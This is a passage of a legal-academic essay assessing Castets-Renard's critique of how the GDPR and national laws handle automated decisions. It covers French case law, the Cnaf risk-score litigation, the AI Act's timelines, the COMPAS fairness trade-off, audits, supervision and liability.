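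Other parts of the reasoning are harder to defend. In 37 judgments, the courts added that the notice only helps people request information and does not affect whether the decision is lawful. Eight judgments applied the duty only where the algorithm was the "sole" basis for the decision, although that word does not appear in Article L311-3-1. Five others, including one by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that a partial basis is enough. In five cases, the judges faulted claimants for not proving that the administration had used an algorithm, although only the administration could know this.

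The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment might change this. The Défenseur des droits, the French rights ombudsman, argued in a 2024 report that the court's reasoning could apply to such scores. Ducros and colleagues are more cautious, because the court treated the credit score as a decision separate from the bank's refusal. They suggest that claimants should challenge their selection for a check directly. A claimant would still have to show that the selection significantly affects her, which is less obvious for an inspection than for a refused loan.

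### The exception for university admissions

Parliament also made an exception for Parcoursup, the national platform for admission to higher education. Universities may use algorithms to sort applications before a panel examines them. The exception treats universities as having met the Code's duties if they tell applicants that they can request the criteria and the academic reasons for the decision. A rejected applicant can therefore learn that mathematics grades mattered, but has no right under this exception to see how much weight the algorithm gave them.

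The students' union UNEF challenged the rule. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld it in decision 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020, because the rule protects the confidentiality of the panels' deliberations and because a university may not base its decision exclusively on an algorithm. But the Conseil required each institution to publish a report after the admissions round, setting out its criteria and, where relevant, how far it had used algorithms. Outsiders can therefore examine the process, but only after the applicants have received their answers.

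### The challenge to the family benefits score

The largest French case concerns the national family benefits agency, Cnaf, which gives each recipient a risk score. Cnaf (2026) says that local offices select some files because of inconsistencies in the data and others because of the score, which it describes as an aid to its inspectors. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), a French digital rights association, the system analyses the data of 32 million people and produces 13 million scores a month.

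On 15 October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État to annul the agency's refusal to abandon the system. Because they are challenging the scoring itself, the court cannot resolve the case by treating the selection of a file as separate from the later demand for repayment. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that an internal agency study from 2025 recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice.

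The agency seems to have taken the legal risk seriously. Its ethics committee noted a high risk of litigation across Europe over such models and expected a debate about random checks to be hard to avoid, according to minutes published by Cnaf (2025). In January 2026 the agency introduced a new model and put its source code online. Five days later, the agency filed a brief in which it still defended keeping the code secret, as La Quadrature du Net (2026) pointed out to the court.

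The claimants' complaint concerns the model the agency was using when it refused to abandon the system, so the published code doesn't settle it. La Quadrature du Net requested that older version under the Code on 28 January, and the agency had not replied by the association's next filing in February. The Conseil d'État had not ruled by then, and the claimants expected a hearing in the spring.

### Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom

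Castets-Renard compares France with three other countries to show how differently legislatures used the same opening clause.

Germany added an exception for insurance. An insurer may automate a decision under an insurance contract if the decision grants the person's request or applies binding rules on payment for medical treatment. In the second case, the insurer must provide human review unless it grants the request in full. Castets-Renard describes this as an exception for the healthcare sector, probably because such decisions may use health data, but the German text she quotes concerns insurance contracts.

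Ireland permits solely automated decisions that legislation authorises or requires. The decision must also either grant the person's request or come with safeguards, including a chance to make representations. Castets-Renard considers this exception very broad and writes that safeguards alone would be enough. But the provision in her footnote joins the two requirements with "and", so a controller that has safeguards but no statutory authority cannot use the exception.

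Under the United Kingdom's 2018 law, a controller that made an automated decision authorised by law had to notify the person in writing. The person could then ask the controller to reconsider the decision or take a new one that was not solely automated. Castets-Renard liked this second chance, but noted that it does not address bias or opacity.

British law has since moved much further from the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that generally let a controller make significant decisions solely by automated means without relying on an exception. Decisions that use sensitive data remain more tightly restricted. The controller must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Unlike a French lender relying on the contract exception, a British lender can therefore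 automate its refusals without showing that this is necessary for the contract.

### Police and courts

Directive 2016/680, on police and criminal justice data, sets a result that each state must achieve through its own law, so some variation was inevitable. Article 11 requires states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects or significantly affect a person, unless EU or national law authorises them and guarantees at least human intervention.

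French law includes the prohibition without using the exception. Forteza (2018), in *Amendement n° CL104*, proposed the wording, which distinguishes courts from other authorities. Authorities other than courts may not base a decision *solely* on automated processing that predicts or evaluates aspects of someone's personality. The rule for court decisions that assess a person's conduct omits the word "solely", so a judge may not base such a decision even partly on that kind of processing. Castets-Renard interprets the French rules as allowing these tools to assist decision-makers, which is right for the police but understates the restriction on courts.

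Castets-Renard contrasts France's principle of prohibition with a principle of authorisation in Germany and Ireland. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because German law permits automated decisions "only when authorized by law", which is the same rule as the directive's. In practice, a German or Irish statute can authorise a police force to automate a decision, while in France parliament would first have to change the prohibition.

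### Whether national differences defeat the single market

Castets-Renard concludes from these comparisons that the GDPR partly fails to create a digital single market. She argues that companies need one set of rules and that different levels of protection will distort competition between Member States. She calls the consequences "potentially catastrophic" because more and more of the economy depends on algorithms.

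Her comparison shows that the laws differ, but not that the differences do this kind of damage. She names no company that had to redesign a product or stay out of a country. Most of the French rules bind public bodies, such as benefits offices, which do not compete with their counterparts abroad. A bank that lends in both France and Ireland would normally rely on the exceptions for contract or consent, which the GDPR defines for the whole EU. The French duty to disclose the rules of its system on request would add to its costs but would hardly keep it out of the market. The German insurance exception is better evidence for her, since an insurer could automate a decision in Germany that it might have to justify differently elsewhere.

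The Court of Justice has also limited how much national laws can differ since Castets-Renard wrote. National laws that authorise automated decisions must now contain the safeguards it listed in *SCHUFA*, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* it ruled out a national rule that generally put trade secrets above the right of access. The United Kingdom has diverged most, but it has left the single market.

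Castets-Renard's two complaints about European law are also in tension. If the GDPR is too weak, states should add their own protections, as France did, but each addition makes the rules more diverse. She acknowledges in her conclusion that stronger national guarantees would leave companies and data subjects with more sets of rules to navigate.

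## Her proposals for accountability beyond data protection

Castets-Renard spends only about two pages on solutions, which she offers as a basis for discussion. She wants to improve algorithmic systems and keep using them. Most of her proposals would let outsiders check how a system treats people in general, which she thinks data protection law is badly suited to do.

Castets-Renard proposes measures beyond data protection law partly because, she argues, that law gives rights to individuals, while discrimination falls on groups. Some systems also affect people without evaluating anyone in particular. She cites research by Kristian Lum and William Isaac on PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will occur. Drug arrests were concentrated in non-white areas, although estimates showed drug crime throughout the city. Software trained on those arrests would direct police back to the same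 areas.

She also doubts that anyone can enforce the existing rules. Many Member States lack the resources to oversee complex algorithms. In France the CNIL shares the work with the DGCCRF, the consumer protection and competition authority, and she thinks neither has enough staff or powers. Consumer and competition law are also involved, so a data protection authority sees only part of the problem. She thinks ethical codes are no substitute because they are too vague to enforce.

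Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, describe the GDPR more favourably. They argue that it goes beyond individual rights and aims to build "systemic accountability over time", meaning that an institution must justify how it designed and uses a decision-making system to someone with the power to oversee it. For example, a bank must assess the risks under Article 35 before it starts systematically profiling applicants to decide on loans, and must consult the data protection authority if high risks remain, even if no applicant ever complains.

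This answers part of Castets-Renard's objection. But the bank does not have to publish its assessment, and the duty applies only where personal data are involved. Gillis and Simons themselves think that the GDPR's focus on privacy limits it, because information about individual decisions doesn't help people understand the system that produces them.

### A law of its own

Castets-Renard's last recommendation is to regulate algorithmic decisions separately from personal data. She doesn't specify which algorithms the new law would cover, and her definition of an algorithm, a sequence of instructions telling a computer what to do, would include a payroll program. She also doesn't say whether this law or data protection law should prevail when a system falls under both.

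The AI Act of 2024 is a separate law of this general kind, though it covers only AI systems. It bans some practices and imposes detailed requirements on high-risk systems. It divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer. With a credit score, the agency would typically be the provider and the bank the deployer. The GDPR still applies, so the agency and the bank must each comply with both laws.

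The AI Act remains partly tied to data protection. Its preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, cites Article 114 of the EU treaty, on the single market, and Article 16, on personal data, as its legal basis. The EU needed Article 16 for the Act's limits on police use of biometric identification.

The resemblance does not show that Castets-Renard influenced the Act, because others were already making similar demands. She cites a 2017 article in which Andrew Tutt called for "an FDA for algorithms", a reference to the American agency that approves medicines.

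Most of the rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) gives the lack of technical standards as the main reason for the delay. The regulation's preamble also cites Member States' lateness in setting up their authorities.

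If an agency puts a scoring system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it until the agency significantly changes its design. This exemption also covers other copies of the same model. Lenders update their scores regularly, so much will depend on how far they can retrain a model before the change counts as significant. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

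### Disclosure and explanation

Castets-Renard considers disclosure the most important improvement. She wants an organisation to disclose that it uses an automated decision system, why it does so and what the system is for. It should also say which data went into the model and why, describe how the developers analysed the data, and publish performance figures, though she doesn't ask for source code.

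The Brennan Center for Justice, a research institute, asked the New York City police for information about their predictive policing systems. The police objected that they had to protect the supplier's trade secrets and that publishing test results would discourage other suppliers. In December 2017 a court ordered them to disclose output data but not input data. Castets-Renard calls this a first step. Under her proposal the public would also learn about the inputs, which it needs to spot data that reflect past discrimination.

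She writes of "residents" and "policy goals", which suggests that she was thinking of public bodies. A city can report whether a system has met the goal the council set for it. A bank's goal is profit, and applicants would learn little about whether it treats them fairly from a figure showing that its score reduces defaults. She doesn't say which performance figures a company must publish or who would check them.

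The AI Act distributes much of this information differently. Article 13, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The credit agency must therefore explain its system to the bank. The bank must tell applicants that it uses the system, and the provider must enter the system's purpose, inputs and basic logic in an EU database. Most of the database will be public, but police and migration systems will be listed in a restricted section. The Act does not require performance figures in the database, so applicants will get most of the information Castets-Renard wanted, but not evidence of whether the system works.

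She also suggests that lawmakers could prohibit an algorithm if nobody can explain it to the people who ask. She bases this on the Conseil constitutionnel's limits on secret and self-revising algorithms, which bind French public bodies, and would extend the duty to explain to private companies. A bank would then have to give up a model it could not explain, even if that model wrongly refused fewer people than a simpler one. Castets-Renard does not discuss this drawback. She also does not say how detailed the explanation must be, or whether the prohibition would apply when an employee makes the final decision.

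The AI Act bans systems for what they do, such as manipulating people, and not for being opaque. But its requirements, such as the right to an explanation in Article 86, do apply to private companies.

### What an audit for bias would measure

Castets-Renard says that audits are the best way to detect bias, and that scholars or public regulators could carry them out while respecting trade secrets. Her main example is COMPAS, software that several American states used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected that he could not challenge the accuracy of secret software. The state's Supreme Court ruled the same year that judges could consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, because the score was only one part of the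 decision.

The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. If two groups reoffend at different rates and a tool's high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups unless its predictions are perfect. In her data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years.

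The relation between these quantities is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, and p is the share of the group that reoffends. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups but p differs, FPR must differ too.

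In the invented example below, the tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| People wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

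Two auditors can work from the same figures, make no mistakes, and still reach different conclusions about the tool. One who asks whether a flag means the same thing in both groups will approve it, while one who asks how often it flags people who would not have reoffended will find that it does so more than twice as often in group A.

A regulator could demand both equal false positive rates and equally reliable flags. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 17%, the tool could then flag only about 129 of the group's 500 reoffenders and would miss the other 371. Chouldechova estimated that in the real data, the same correction would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the flags differ in reliability, for instance by using a different threshold for each group. But two people with the same score could then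 be treated differently because of their race, and a legislature has to decide whether to accept that.

Castets-Renard cites Chouldechova as finding that the data behind COMPAS were biased, rather than the model. This misreports the result, since the gap in error rates between groups follows from their different reoffending rates even if the data are accurate. Chouldechova treats biased data as a further problem. Police solve fewer than half of violent crimes and about a fifth of property crimes, so the records show many reoffenders as people who did not reoffend. If the police catch members of one group more often, an audit based on those records could be misleading.

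Lenders face a version of this problem because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Castets-Renard notes elsewhere in her article that people disagree about what makes an algorithm fair. The audits she proposes require a definition of fairness, which she doesn't provide.

### Who would carry out the audit

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not specify a measure either. Technical standards may do so. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*). A standards committee could therefore end up choosing between the two auditors above, although the choice is political.

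The Act also does not generally require an outside audit. Among systems that are high-risk because of their use, only biometric ones may need an assessment by an independent body. The provider of a credit score, for example, checks its own product. Regulators can investigate afterwards. If other tests prove insufficient, they can demand source code, which Castets-Renard did not think necessary. The Act gives scholars no general right of access.

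Auditors also need to know who belongs to which group. The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic origin or health, so a bank may not hold the information it needs to test for discrimination. The July 2026 regulation lets providers and deployers use such data to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data would not suffice. They must delete the data afterwards and may not pass them to anyone else. A bank could therefore run the test itself but would need another legal basis to send the data to a university.

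Equality bodies may be better placed than scholars to examine these systems. Article 77 of the Act lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights obtain a system's documentation. Under the amended version, they request it from the authority that supervises AI systems, which must get it from the company if necessary. The French Défenseur des droits, for example, could examine a recruitment system without waiting for a rejected applicant to complain. This power addresses Castets-Renard's point about groups better than any individual right does. However, companies do not have to produce most of the documentation until the high-risk rules apply.

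### Impact assessments in her later work

Castets-Renard's 2021 chapter, *Human Rights and Algorithmic Impact Assessment for Predictive Policing* (Cambridge University Press), focuses on impact assessments, which are not among her 2019 proposals. She argues that ethical principles help to identify risks but do not specify what designers or users should do about them. She recommends a method that the Canadian government adopted in 2019 for administrative decisions.

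Under the Canadian directive, the official responsible for a system completes a questionnaire before putting it into use. The answers place the system at one of four levels, and the duties become stricter as the level rises. Castets-Renard would put predictive policing at level III or higher. The police would have to tell the public about the system and the data used to train it, give a meaningful explanation of decisions, and leave the final decision to a person. They would also have to test the data for bias before using the system and monitor the results afterwards. If the assessment came before the purchase, citizens and elected officials could object before any harm occurred.

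Castets-Renard wants the EU, rather than each Member State, to adopt the rules in the Canadian directive, which is consistent with her earlier complaint about differing national laws. The directive does not apply to criminal justice, so her proposal would extend its scope. She also points out that the method does not require anyone to show that the system is effective. Kent Police in England used PredPol from 2013 to 2018 and found it difficult to prove that the software had reduced crime.

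This proposal is more concrete than her earlier ones, but it puts the official who wants to use the system in charge of assessing it. A police force that believes in its software may answer the questionnaire in the software's favor. The outside audits she recommended in 2019 would be a useful check, and the two proposals work better together.

The AI Act adopts a similar tool. Public authorities that use high-risk systems, and companies that use them to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, must first carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. They have to identify the groups the system may affect and the harm it may cause, and send the results to the supervisory authority. Most private employers that use recruitment software are exempt. Castets-Renard wanted the public to have an opportunity to object, which the assessment does not provide. The requirement also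 does not apply until December 2027.

On predictive policing, the Act goes further than requiring an assessment. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality traits. The ban does not cover software that only predicts where crimes will occur, which Castets-Renard also considered less dangerous to fundamental rights.

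### A powerful regulator

Castets-Renard wants a regulator whose jurisdiction includes consumer and competition issues, with substantial resources and strong penalties. She doesn't say whether it should be national or European, or what would happen to the data protection authorities. A single regulator could look at the credit agency, the bank and the market between them. It would also need expertise in fields as different as insurance and policing.

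The EU chose to divide supervision between the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises AI systems built on general-purpose models when the same company or group develops both, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can impose fines, and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to cooperate. National authorities supervise most other systems, and Cooley notes that they keep responsibility for financial institutions and law enforcement. Our loan applicant would therefore have to complain to a national authority.

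In September 2025, the French government published a plan, subject to parliament's approval, to divide these authorities' duties among several existing bodies. The DGCCRF would coordinate, the CNIL would oversee many of the uses that affect fundamental rights, and the banking supervisor would handle credit scoring. The plan gave leading roles to the DGCCRF and the CNIL, both of which Castets-Renard had called too weak in 2019. Coordination might solve the problem of divided jurisdiction, but it would not provide the staff she said they lacked.

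VdA's *AI Act User Friendly Version* gives the maximum penalty for prohibited practices as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A large company that breaches the high-risk rules faces at most €15 million or 3%, which is less than the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% for violating the rights of data subjects.

### Liability

Castets-Renard's proposal on liability is the least developed. She asks when specific rules should make the controller liable "without consideration of the outcomes generated by the algorithms". This could mean that a bank, for example, should pay for harm even if it could not have foreseen what its software would do, or that it should be liable for using a badly designed system whether or not the result was wrong. The first reading fits better with her earlier argument that responsibility for software is hard to assign because many people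 work on a system, errors are inevitable, organisations blame the computer, and owners do not accept liability for their software.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software, without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. But the directive compensates only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it does not cover the wrongful refusal of a loan, even if the refusal is discriminatory. It is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, while Castets-Renard was asking about the organisation that uses the system.

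The proposed AI Liability Directive would have come closer to what she wanted. The Commission presented it in 2022 to help people claim compensation for harm caused by someone's fault in developing or using AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the system's output. Claimants would still have had to show a form of damage that national law recognised. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

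Our applicant would therefore have to rely on national law or on Article 82 of the GDPR, which lets her claim compensation from a controller whose breach of the regulation has harmed her. She would have to prove the breach and the harm, but the bank could escape liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible.
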